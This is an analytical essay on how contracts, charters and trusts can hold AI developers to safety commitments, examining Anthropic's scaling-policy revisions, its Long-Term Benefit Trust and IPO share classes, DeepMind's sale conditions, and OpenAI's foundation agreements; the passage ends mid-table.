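Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what the parties must do in every possible situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, and better drafting would not fix this, because nobody can describe an invention before it exists. When something unforeseen happens, the parties renegotiate, and the result depends on who can refuse a new deal without serious loss.

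A safety test written into an investment contract may not cover abilities that models gain later. Suppose a developer agreed in a 2023 contract to let an evaluator test whether its chatbot would explain how to build a weapon. Language models were then essentially chat interfaces, but they now browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions (Anthropic, 2026). The developer's 2026 model passes the weapons test but can break into computer networks. The investor wants a test for that too, and the developer replies that the contract covers only what the chatbot writes. The developer will probably agree to the new test if it needs another $1 billion from this investor, but if it has plenty of cash, the investor will have to offer something in return.

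Vague wording goes out of date more slowly than exact wording, but almost any conduct can satisfy it. Variant's examples include Vital Farms, a food company and public benefit corporation whose charter lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its benefits. It is hard to imagine what evidence would prove a breach. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is a little better because a judge could compare the developer with its competitors, but that helps only if the competitors are careful.

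Exact wording also encourages the developer to do only what it promised. *Contracts with (Social) benefits* (Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues, 2021) draws on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, which distinguishes "perfunctory" performance, the bare minimum a contract requires, from "consummate" performance, which honors its spirit. A party that feels badly treated can withhold consummate performance without breaking the contract, which Hart and Moore call shading. A developer that resents its evaluator could provide exactly 30 days and the agreed number of computers without mentioning odd behavior its engineers saw in training.

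The parties can avoid some of this by fixing who decides and by what procedure, while leaving the content of the decision open. The model covenant does this with its evaluator. The word "risk" remains vague, but one body now has the job of interpreting it. Geczy and colleagues cite a second theory, by Ronald Gilson and co-authors, under which oversight committees are preferable for goals that people can observe but not easily measure. Safety is arguably such a goal. Drafters should therefore probably spend more effort on how to choose, inform and protect the evaluator than on perfecting the threshold.

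### Anthropic's changes to its own safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary policy, not an investment contract, and the company's board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But it is a detailed public record of what happened to precise safety promises as the technology changed, and it helps explain why a developer would resist making such promises in a contract with another party.

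The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, tied required safeguards to levels of model capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic had trouble with even the small details of its safety policy. In the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It extended the testing interval from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. It had also promised early on to define the fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus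 4 under third-level protections without the detailed warning-sign tests for the fourth level that it had originally promised. Anthropic answered that a later revision had replaced the 2023 text and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. One reason it gave was that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. Anthropic also doubted that it could provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had described the highest level of security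 for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can show strong safeguards and Anthropic has yet to match them. For future models, Anthropic also drops fixed lists of controls, which it now considers "overly rigid", and instead asks developers to argue convincingly that their systems are safe.

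Anthropic had to correct its rewritten policy within weeks. The policy set one threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that "progress" could mean AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. In May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, the fifth version in less than five months.

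According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders felt that the February rewrite broke Anthropic's commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic's reasons seem convincing for tests and lists of controls, since a rigid contract would have put it in breach over three days. They are less convincing for withdrawing the broader promise to pause, because it was foreseeable in 2023 that rivals might not pause too. If an outside body had held that promise under a contract, Anthropic could still have changed it, but only with that body's consent.

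A developer can also hold back without a contract. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay goes further than the position thezvi found in the prospectus, which was that Anthropic would slow down only together with its competitors. But nobody outside the company could have demanded the delay, or objected if Anthropic had ended it a week later. Amodei also called for a law that would let regulators block releases and even internal training, which would make the restraint independent of both the developer and its investors.

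### Who gains from a breach or a waiver

Wang and Soni report that Anthropic's prospectus describes overlapping releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier", because new models bring in customers and revenue. A covenant that blocks a release therefore has to withstand considerable financial pressure.

Suppose a release is worth $5 billion to a developer, roughly what Anthropic's sales brought in every four weeks in the third quarter of 2026. The evaluator has refused to approve it. The covenant sets a penalty of $2 billion, and there is a 50 percent chance that anyone will discover a breach. (The release would be public, but the developer might conceal that the model was above the risk level.) The expected penalty is $1 billion, so the developer gains $4 billion on average by breaking its promise. Ignoring reputation and conscience, the penalty deters a breach only if

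chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from the breach

With a 50 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be at least $10 billion. A $2 billion penalty would be too small even if detection were certain.

A developer gains less from a breach if the evaluator is slow but would eventually approve the model. If approval would come in three months, a breach gives the developer only three months of earlier sales. If those are worth $800 million, an expected penalty of $1 billion is enough to deter it. Modest penalties can therefore deter early release, even though they cannot stop a developer from releasing a valuable model that the evaluator would never approve. A quick evaluator also reduces the sales a developer loses by keeping its promise.

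The investor who holds the promise has a conflict of its own. With 10 percent of the company, it gains about $500 million if it waives the covenant and lets the release go ahead. A penalty does not necessarily help, because the result depends on who receives it:

| What happens | Gain to the company | Gain to the 10% investor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer holds the model back | nothing | nothing |
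| The investor waives the covenant | $5 billion | $500 million |
| The developer breaches and pays $2 billion to a charity | $3 billion | $300 million |
| The developer breaches and pays $2 billion to this investor | $3 billion | $2.3 billion |

If a developer must pay its investor a penalty for breaking a safety promise, the investor does best when the developer breaks it. The covenant then becomes a fee for releasing dangerous models, and the public, which bears the danger, receives none of the money.

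Investors have some reason to be careful, since an accident could destroy the company. But if the 10 percent stake is worth $20 billion, a purely financial investor would waive the safety promise for a $500 million gain as long as the release adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the chance of losing the whole stake.

Spreading the decision among many investors may make a waiver more likely. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts an argument by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about takeovers. A shareholder with a tiny fraction of the votes does not feel responsible for the outcome, so she may sell to a bidder whose plans she dislikes if the price is good. She might sign a waiver for the same reason. The chapter adds that employees and suppliers who own part of a developer also push it toward profit. If employees held 15 percent, this release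 would be worth $750 million to them, and they could threaten to leave.

The developer could give the right to an outside body that owns no shares and may not accept payment for its consent, so that it gains nothing by waiving the right. The body would need its own money for lawyers, a right to see the evaluator's findings, and protection against removal, which the directors guarding Ben & Jerry's social mission turned out to lack. Investors could still use their control of money and computers to apply informal pressure, as Weiss warns, but they could at least promise in advance not to sue directors who delay a release for safety reasons.

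With staged funding, nobody has to catch the developer breaking its promise. If an investor holds back $10 billion until the evaluator issues a certificate, the developer needs the certificate to get paid. But the threat is only as strong as the developer's need for the money. A developer that can raise the $10 billion elsewhere by selling shares at a 10 percent lower price gives up about $1.1 billion of extra stock, much less than the release is worth. Anthropic, with more than $130 billion in hand, could wait. An investor who expects to gain $500 million from the release might also pay without the certificate, unless an independent agent holds the money and may not pay it out early.

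The charter could also automatically give the outside body the power to appoint most of the directors if the developer releases a model without a certificate. The managers who ordered the release would risk their jobs, which may frighten them more than a fine that falls on shareholders. But the term would apply equally to a reckless release and a clerical mistake, so the developer would probably insist on a few days to withdraw the model before the outside body gains this power.

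### What impact investors put in their contracts

Private developers seldom publish their side letters, so outsiders cannot tell how many contain a safety covenant. Impact investing offers better evidence. Impact funds seek a social or environmental benefit as well as a return, so they face a similar problem of writing a nonfinancial goal into a contract.

Geczy and colleagues collected 207 legal documents from 53 impact funds, dated between 1988 and 2016. Of these, 111 governed the funds' relations with their own investors, and 96 were agreements with the companies the funds backed. Trained law students recorded which terms each document contained.

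| Term | Funds' agreements with their investors | Agreements with companies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one term on impact (for funds, a specific action) | 94% | 64% |
| Measurement of the benefit | 72% | 20% |
| Outside monitoring, reporting or measurement | 28% | 9% |
| A committee on impact | 17% | 0% |
| Pay that depends on impact | 9% | 2% |

The funds promised their own investors much more than they obtained from companies. The company agreements are the better comparison with the model covenant. Only 9 percent of them provided for outside measurement, let alone an outsider's approval. The most common specific power, found in 43 percent, was a veto over departures from the business plan. Only 3 percent included terms meant to preserve the company's mission after the fund sold its stake.

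Work by Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom may explain why pay is rarely tied to impact. If an employee has two tasks and earns a bonus for the one that is easier to measure, she tends to neglect the other. A developer that rewarded staff for revenue would risk having them neglect safety. But a bonus for passing a particular safety test could be just as harmful, because staff might train the model only to do well on that test. By the same theory, impact funds should perhaps have avoided large financial bonuses, yet most kept them. Geczy and colleagues suggest that oversight partly made up for this. In 80 percent of the company agreements, the fund had a guaranteed board seat, although it held only 21 percent of the votes on average and never a majority.

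Funds that sought full market returns wrote impact terms into 70 percent of their company agreements, compared with 46 percent for funds that accepted lower returns. Geczy and colleagues think that people who mostly agree can rely on each other, while those whose financial aims conflict more with the social goal need firmer terms. If so, a safety covenant would be most useful between a developer and an investor with strong commercial motives, though they would also be the most tempted to waive it.

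The study records what the parties wrote but does not measure whether any promise changed a company's behavior. The funds volunteered their documents, and more than half managed less than $50 million. Most of the company documents were term sheets, so the final contracts may have contained more impact terms than the table shows. Still, lawyers evidently know how to write a social goal into an investment contract, and even investors who cared about that goal rarely had an outsider check whether it was met.

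### Bonds with a penalty for missed targets

Sustainability-linked bonds come closer to imposing an automatic consequence. The borrower sets a target, such as cutting emissions by a certain year, and pays more interest if it misses. A common increase is 0.25 percentage points, or $2.5 million a year on a $1 billion bond.

Enel, the Italian energy company that pioneered these bonds in 2019, missed its 2023 target of emitting no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. It emitted 160, and partly blamed the extra coal power that Italy called for during Europe's gas crisis, which nobody had planned for when Enel issued the bonds. The contract tied the interest to a number that auditors could check, so the interest still rose without investors having to prove bad faith or decide whether to enforce the term.

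A borrower can profit from such a bond even if it misses the target. Suppose investors accept an interest rate 0.1 percentage points lower for seven years because they like the promise, and the 0.25-point penalty applies only to the last two years. The borrower saves 0.7 percent of the loan in interest and pays 0.5 percent in penalties.

A penalty of the usual size would be trivial for an AI developer. On a $10 billion loan, it would be $25 million a year, compared with $5 billion from a release. Lenders can demand far more when they care enough. Under the notes that Anthropic may issue to Broadcom, missing the revenue conditions could cost Anthropic almost $1.7 billion a year in extra interest. A safety condition with the same penalty would cancel out the $5 billion gain in about three years. But it would need a measure as easy to check as grams of carbon dioxide, and Anthropic's experience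 with its own thresholds suggests that no such measure yet exists for the most serious risks.

### DeepMind's conditions

DeepMind's founders sought safety promises when they sold the company to Google in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. According to press accounts, Google agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance, and to have an ethics board oversee its use. The companies have not published the agreement, so outsiders do not know how it defined these terms, what remedy it provided or who could change it.

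Variant notes that the ethics board met only once before Google replaced it. Elon Musk, who reportedly hosted that meeting at SpaceX, helped found OpenAI a few months later. A board member with a rival company is hard to trust with confidential information, so a covenant that relies on independent overseers needs a rule for replacing them when their interests change.

The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one. The founders had much more bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. By 2021 Google owned all the shares, paid for the computers and employed the researchers, so the founders' main remaining threat was to leave. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind into its main AI group.

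Google also made a public promise in 2018. After employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both exclusions in February 2025. Google could rewrite those principles alone, so the change does not prove that it broke the 2014 agreement. If that agreement did ban military work, the founders who had negotiated it were best placed to object. One of them, Demis Hassabis, still ran DeepMind and co-wrote the post announcing Google's new principles.

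## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before and after its share sale

DeepMind's founders sold all their shares to Google in return for a promise of oversight. Anthropic instead created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it a share in the company. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and now have the right to elect most of its board. Critics doubted from the start that the trustees could use this power against the wishes of Anthropic's owners, and the share sale of November 2026 changed which owners the trustees have to worry about.

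### A share that only elects directors

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but shareholders still chose its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as Anthropic's main addition to that legal form. In its announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explained that it wanted directors to have the incentive and accountability to balance profit and public benefit at "key junctures", when its decisions would affect people far beyond the company.

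When its Series C funding round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. The trust originally had 1,000 of these shares, and an amendment in September 2026 merged them into one. The share pays no dividends and the trustees cannot sell it. Acting together, they can use it to elect and remove certain directors.

The Trust has places for five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author. The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment, but they do not need its consent.

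The trust's power grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. In 2023, Anthropic said the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. According to Zinner, it gained the right to fill four of the seven seats in February 2026. Its directors first held a majority in April, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blogger's reading of the charter. That left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties.

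The trustees have changed too. Paul Christiano, one of the first five and a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, left in 2024. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. It has since announced that Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, has joined. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health. Thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not one for AI safety. That seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds, although people of this standing may find it easier to resist pressure from a company, and they can hire technical advisers.

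### What the trustees can do about a dangerous release

If the trustees learn that Anthropic is about to release a model they consider unsafe, they can urge the directors they elected to act, and replace any who refuse. If those directors have enough votes, the board can postpone the release or replace Amodei as chief executive. The trustees cannot order the company to stop, because management runs it from day to day, and they cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit points out.

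This takes time, and the trustees may learn of an action too late. The charter partly addresses this by requiring Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions. Loops gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The first would cover an attempt to escape the trust by moving Anthropic's models into another company. But notice is only useful if the trust's directors can then stop the transaction.

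A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. The charter, as loops reads it, gives the trust notice of some decisions but no veto. The article may have meant that the trust can block decisions through its directors, or the unpublished trust agreement may give the trust more power than the charter does.

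The directors also have no duty to follow the trustees' instructions, and a director who honestly thinks the model is safe enough may vote to release it. The trustees do have some influence over who first studies whether it is safe enough. In October 2026, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by The Standard. Both hold board seats that the trust fills.

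### The "powerless" debate

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed "failsafe" provisions that allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic justified these provisions by calling the trust an experiment that might need correction. It said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but did not give the percentages.

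In 2024 critics argued on online forums that the trust might be powerless if investors could vote to abolish it. Trustees would probably avoid decisions that investors disliked, so the investors would never need to hold the vote. Anthropic had published neither the threshold for such a vote nor the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how serious the problem was. Amazon and Google had agreed to invest billions of dollars in the company, and the critics wondered whether they could provide most of the votes.

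Anthropic answered that last concern fairly quickly. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and that their holdings would not count toward the supermajority. The critics had also noticed a clause that let long-standing groups of shareholders "enforce" the trust, which sounded like a way for investors to control the trustees. A more innocent explanation is that a trust that exists for a purpose has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees broke its rules, so somebody else needs the right to sue. At least one critic accepted this explanation but remained suspicious.

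Figures for the threshold emerged later. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a page in the machine-generated database Longterm Wiki, lists it as 75 percent of the voting power until November 2025. A check on the same page rates this claim only partly correct because the 75 percent applied under certain conditions. Commentators have also reported 85 percent, apparently for the period after that. Shareholders with just over a quarter of the votes could have saved the trust at the 75 percent threshold, and those with just over 15 percent could have done so at 85 percent.

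By September 2026 the charter itself did not let shareholders override the trust. Loops found only a procedure for converting Class T stock into ordinary common stock, which required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Shareholders could not easily have rewritten the charter either, since directors loyal to the trust could decline to propose an amendment. Loops therefore inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. The trust also appeared to have signed a voting agreement with the company's main shareholders, but outsiders could not check whether that agreement restricted the trust's choice of directors.

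"Powerless" was probably too strong, at least for the trust during Anthropic's last years as a private company. Anthropic's largest corporate investors had no votes, and the rest would have needed near-unanimity. But the critics were right that Anthropic was asking the public to rely on a safeguard whose most important clause it kept secret.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's structure "novel" and describes five classes of common stock:

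| Class | Main holders | Vote on general matters | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and employees | 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | None, but elects most of the board | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% | No |
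| E | Employees other than the founders | None, but votes on certain limited matters | No |

The November 10 amendment set a price range and left the division of power unchanged, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Zinner's account of the final prospectus gives the same percentages. The suppliers that bought $26 billion of shares privately alongside the public offering received only Class N stock, which carries no general votes.

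Class F is the important new share class. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can direct it.

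Four founders could elect someone to one of the three board seats that shareholders fill, even if the other three founders, every employee and every outside investor objected. Founder LLC would cast its 50.1 percent for the candidate, who would win even before the four voted their own Class A shares. Those four founders would together own only about 7 percent of the company. If two founders left and the share remained in force, three people could do the same.

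Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they could not change the result of a general vote "regardless of how they vote". The founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own, so selling more shares will not dilute their power. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which summarizes a CNBC report, adds warnings that the structure could make an unwelcome merger or takeover bid more difficult, and that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC or individual founders might differ from those of other shareholders. In an early copy of the prospectus, which Reuters described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic also warned that its decisions might conflict with its financial interests even in the long term.

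Class F ends once most of the founders have gone, and the employees' Class E shares expire with it. The board then splits into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies once commonly used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers. The effect here should be modest, because a buyer who won every shareholder-elected seat would still hold only three of seven.

### The seventh director

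Most accounts count four directors, and therefore a majority of the board, as the trust's. The cover of the prospectus says that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove them, because there is an important exception.

The trust elects three directors directly. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, HeadTopics' rewrite of an Associated Press story, reports that the trust nominates the fourth but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. HeadTopics also reports that the founders will probably control the committee. HeadTopics is a weak source by itself, but Zinner also reports that one of the trust's four seats requires extra approval, and thezvi calls one seat "trickier" than the others.

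Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can veto one of the trust's directors. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's formal majority, which has therefore helped to give a founder a seat on the committee.

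This matters most when the trust and the founders disagree. Suppose the board is voting on whether to delay a model. The three directors the trust elected directly want to wait, and the three elected by the founders' votes want to release it. The seventh director, whom both sides had to approve, decides the vote, much like the jointly chosen fifth director on an ordinary venture-backed board.

If the two sides cannot agree on anyone, the seat may stay empty, leaving the vote at three to three. Under the September charter, the chief executive would break the tie. If the final charter kept that rule, an empty seat favors the founders, who could gain by rejecting the trust's nominees. Without that rule, a tied motion would ordinarily fail. The tie would then block the model's release if management needed the board's approval, but allow it if the board needed a majority to stop it.

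The trust's protection is therefore weaker than a count of four to three suggests. With three reliable votes, it can force a debate and demand information, but to overrule management it also needs the vote of the seventh director or of a director the founders chose.

### Who can end the trust now

The share sale made public a long-hidden rule. Ending the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders who have voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, says more loosely that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Tallarita similarly told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights".

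These accounts are consistent only if the shareholder vote is a separate requirement. If Founder LLC's 50.1 percent counted toward it, seven founders who agreed would already have a majority and would not need the employees. The founders may therefore have to win a majority of the Class A votes alone.

Anthropic had about 13.25 billion shares after the offering, based on its $1.1 trillion value at $83 a share. Amazon and Google held 28 percent of them, which was 65.5 percent of Class N, so Class N made up about 43 percent of the total. That leaves about 7.6 billion Class A shares, a majority of which is 3.8 billion. The founders' holdings add up to 1.7 billion shares, including some options, according to figures Financial Express lists from the amended prospectus. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, or about 2.8 billion shares at the offer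 price.

| Holders | Class A shares | Part of the Class A vote |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 1.7 billion | 22% |
| Other employees, at most | 2.8 billion | 37% |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.0 billion | 13% |
| Everyone else | 2.1 billion | 28% |

The seven founders and all the employees together have 4.5 billion votes, or 59 percent, which is enough to end the trust even if every outside shareholder opposes them. If a single founder refuses, the trust survives, even if everyone else votes to end it.

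The employees' figure is the least certain. If the $232 billion includes the founders' own shares, founders and employees together have about 37 percent and would need outside support. Employees' unexercised options carry no votes, and NPR reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. The founders could also win without employees' votes, but they would need the votes of more than two-thirds of the outside shareholders.

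Class E shares may be meant for votes like this one. According to thezvi, employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. An employee who gives away Class A shares also gives away the votes that come with them, and Class E shares would let her keep a say on the limited matters they cover. If those matters include ending the trust, employees could have a larger share of the vote than the table shows.

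The new rule moves power from investors to founders, compared with the thresholds that outsiders had pieced together for earlier years. A supermajority of 75 or 85 percent would have been very hard to reach, but investors could in principle have reached it over some founders' objections. Now investors cannot end the trust unless every founder agrees, and if the founders all agree, they need only a simple majority of the other votes.

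This rule concerns abolishing the trust. A smaller amendment, such as a change to the notice requirements or to the number of directors the trust elects, could do as much damage, and a trust meant to protect the mission needs equal protection against both. Thezvi uses the broader word "overrule", which suggests that founders and employees can do more than abolish the trust, but NPR describes only the power to abolish it.

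It is also unclear how the unanimity rule applies as founders leave. If it covers only those who remain, each departure makes the trust easier to end. Thezvi instead expects the trust to effectively run Anthropic in the long run, once enough founders have left and Class F has disappeared. The trust would then elect most of the board and choose its own successors, shareholders would have three seats, and no founder would have control. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but those only require them to balance interests.

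### Protection from investors and dependence on founders

This structure is about as strong a defense as a company with public shareholders can have against investors who would make it hurry. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the problem with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company, but his offer was so far above their advisers' estimates of its value that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. A public benefit corporation's directors can weigh things other than the offer price. At Anthropic, bidders also cannot win a general vote against Founder LLC or replace the trust's directors.

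Investors can still sell their shares, and Anthropic will need their money again. They also influence the company through its stock price. Tallarita expects private investors to press the company if a safety decision makes the price fall. A 10 percent fall would cost employees about $23 billion, based on NPR's estimate of their holdings, and employees' votes could help remove the trust.

The founders are exposed to the share price as well. Each owned about $20 billion of stock at the offer price. They have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would leave each of them about $4 billion. A 10 percent fall in the share price would then cost each of them $400 million. The trustees have no such stake, which is the main reason to involve them. But people with billions of dollars at stake can remove the trustees, so the structure protects the mission only while those people want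 it protected.

There are reasons to think these founders might keep the trust. They left OpenAI together, have stayed together since, and would lose much of their credibility by abolishing a body they had created. All seven must agree to abolish it, so one dissenting founder can save it. Power at Anthropic is also less concentrated than at SpaceX, where Musk holds most of the votes. But seven friends who started a company together are likely to share its blind spots. If they are sincerely wrong about a model's safety, they may all be wrong, and requiring unanimity would not help.

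The trust could be more useful in such a case if its decisions were harder to undo quickly. For instance, if any vote to end the trust took effect only after a year, the trustees would stay in place during the dispute that caused the vote. The founders could still get their way eventually, but not before the release in question. Requiring a public explanation would also make the vote more embarrassing. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter, by contrast, argue for letting investors override a mission guardian. Anthropic's rule now allows this only with the founders' consent.

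### The trust and Mythos

The only public claim that the trust influenced a release comes from Gadinis, who told NPR that the alignment between the trust and the founders had "helped them delay the release of Mythos for several months". In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected partners after internal tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On June 9 the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with additional safeguards, for general use.

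This is an outside expert's interpretation, and it gives the trust a supporting role. Gadinis did not say that the trustees demanded the delay or that management had wanted to go ahead. The trust's directors did not gain a majority until the month Anthropic announced the restriction, and they lost it in May. The founders may well have made the same decision without a trust.

Gadinis added that Anthropic had felt it was "leading the pack" at the time. That fits with its scaling policy, which includes a promise that lapses if Anthropic does not have a significant lead. A harder case would arise if Anthropic had a dangerous model ready while a rival was ahead, and its computing bills were due whether or not it released anything. The trustees might then want to wait when the founders did not. There is no public record of such a disagreement so far.

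## OpenAI's foundation and its agreements with two attorneys general

Only Anthropic's founders and other shareholders can vote to end the trust that protects its mission. OpenAI relies on a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, to protect its mission, and American charities answer to state attorneys general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, negotiated with OpenAI for about a year before they let it restructure in October 2025. Both have since investigated the company, and Bonta sued it in November 2026.

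### The foundation's stake and its votes

The foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26 percent of the company's shares and Microsoft held about 27 percent. Employees and other investors, including SoftBank, held the rest. The foundation's stake has probably shrunk since then. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, calculates that the stake would be 22.3 percent if OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a stake of that size would be worth about $279 billion.

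The foundation's control does not depend on this percentage. It holds Class N common stock, which carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors. (At Anthropic, confusingly, Class N is the stock without ordinary votes.) The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, also lists six things the company may not do without the foundation's written approval:

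- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission stated in its charter
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B stock
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out Class N for harm

The last of these vetoes covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", so it avoids the omission that defeated Benchmark's vetoes at Juniper. The wording on directors gives the foundation the "sole" power to appoint them but only "the power" to remove them, so other shareholders may have some say in removals. The foundation may also give up its Class N shares whenever its board chooses, which would end its vetoes and its power to appoint directors.

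### The committee that can halt a release

The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The memorandum requires the company and the foundation to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Anthropic's charter gives its trustees no comparable veto. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

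It is less clear which decisions the committee must approve. The clause on halting mentions only releases, whereas OpenAI's most serious known incident of 2026 happened while it was testing unreleased models. The approval right seems broader, since it refers to "model development and deployment". But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter.

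The company's charter separately requires its own directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors only have to balance its mission with those interests. If a release were worth $5 billion but carried a risk that was tolerable for shareholders and not for the public, Anthropic's directors could lawfully give some weight to the $5 billion, while OpenAI's could not.

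A director could still believe that a fast release serves the mission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) treats this as an argument that releasing AI broadly makes it safer. Directors who sincerely agreed could approve most releases without considering money. It would be hard to prove in court that they had broken the rule.

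### What the agreements require

Delaware issued a statement of no objection, on condition that OpenAI accept a list of commitments. California signed a memorandum of 28 clauses. The two overlap heavily. The main terms of the California version vary in how firmly they bind:

| Subject | What OpenAI promised | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
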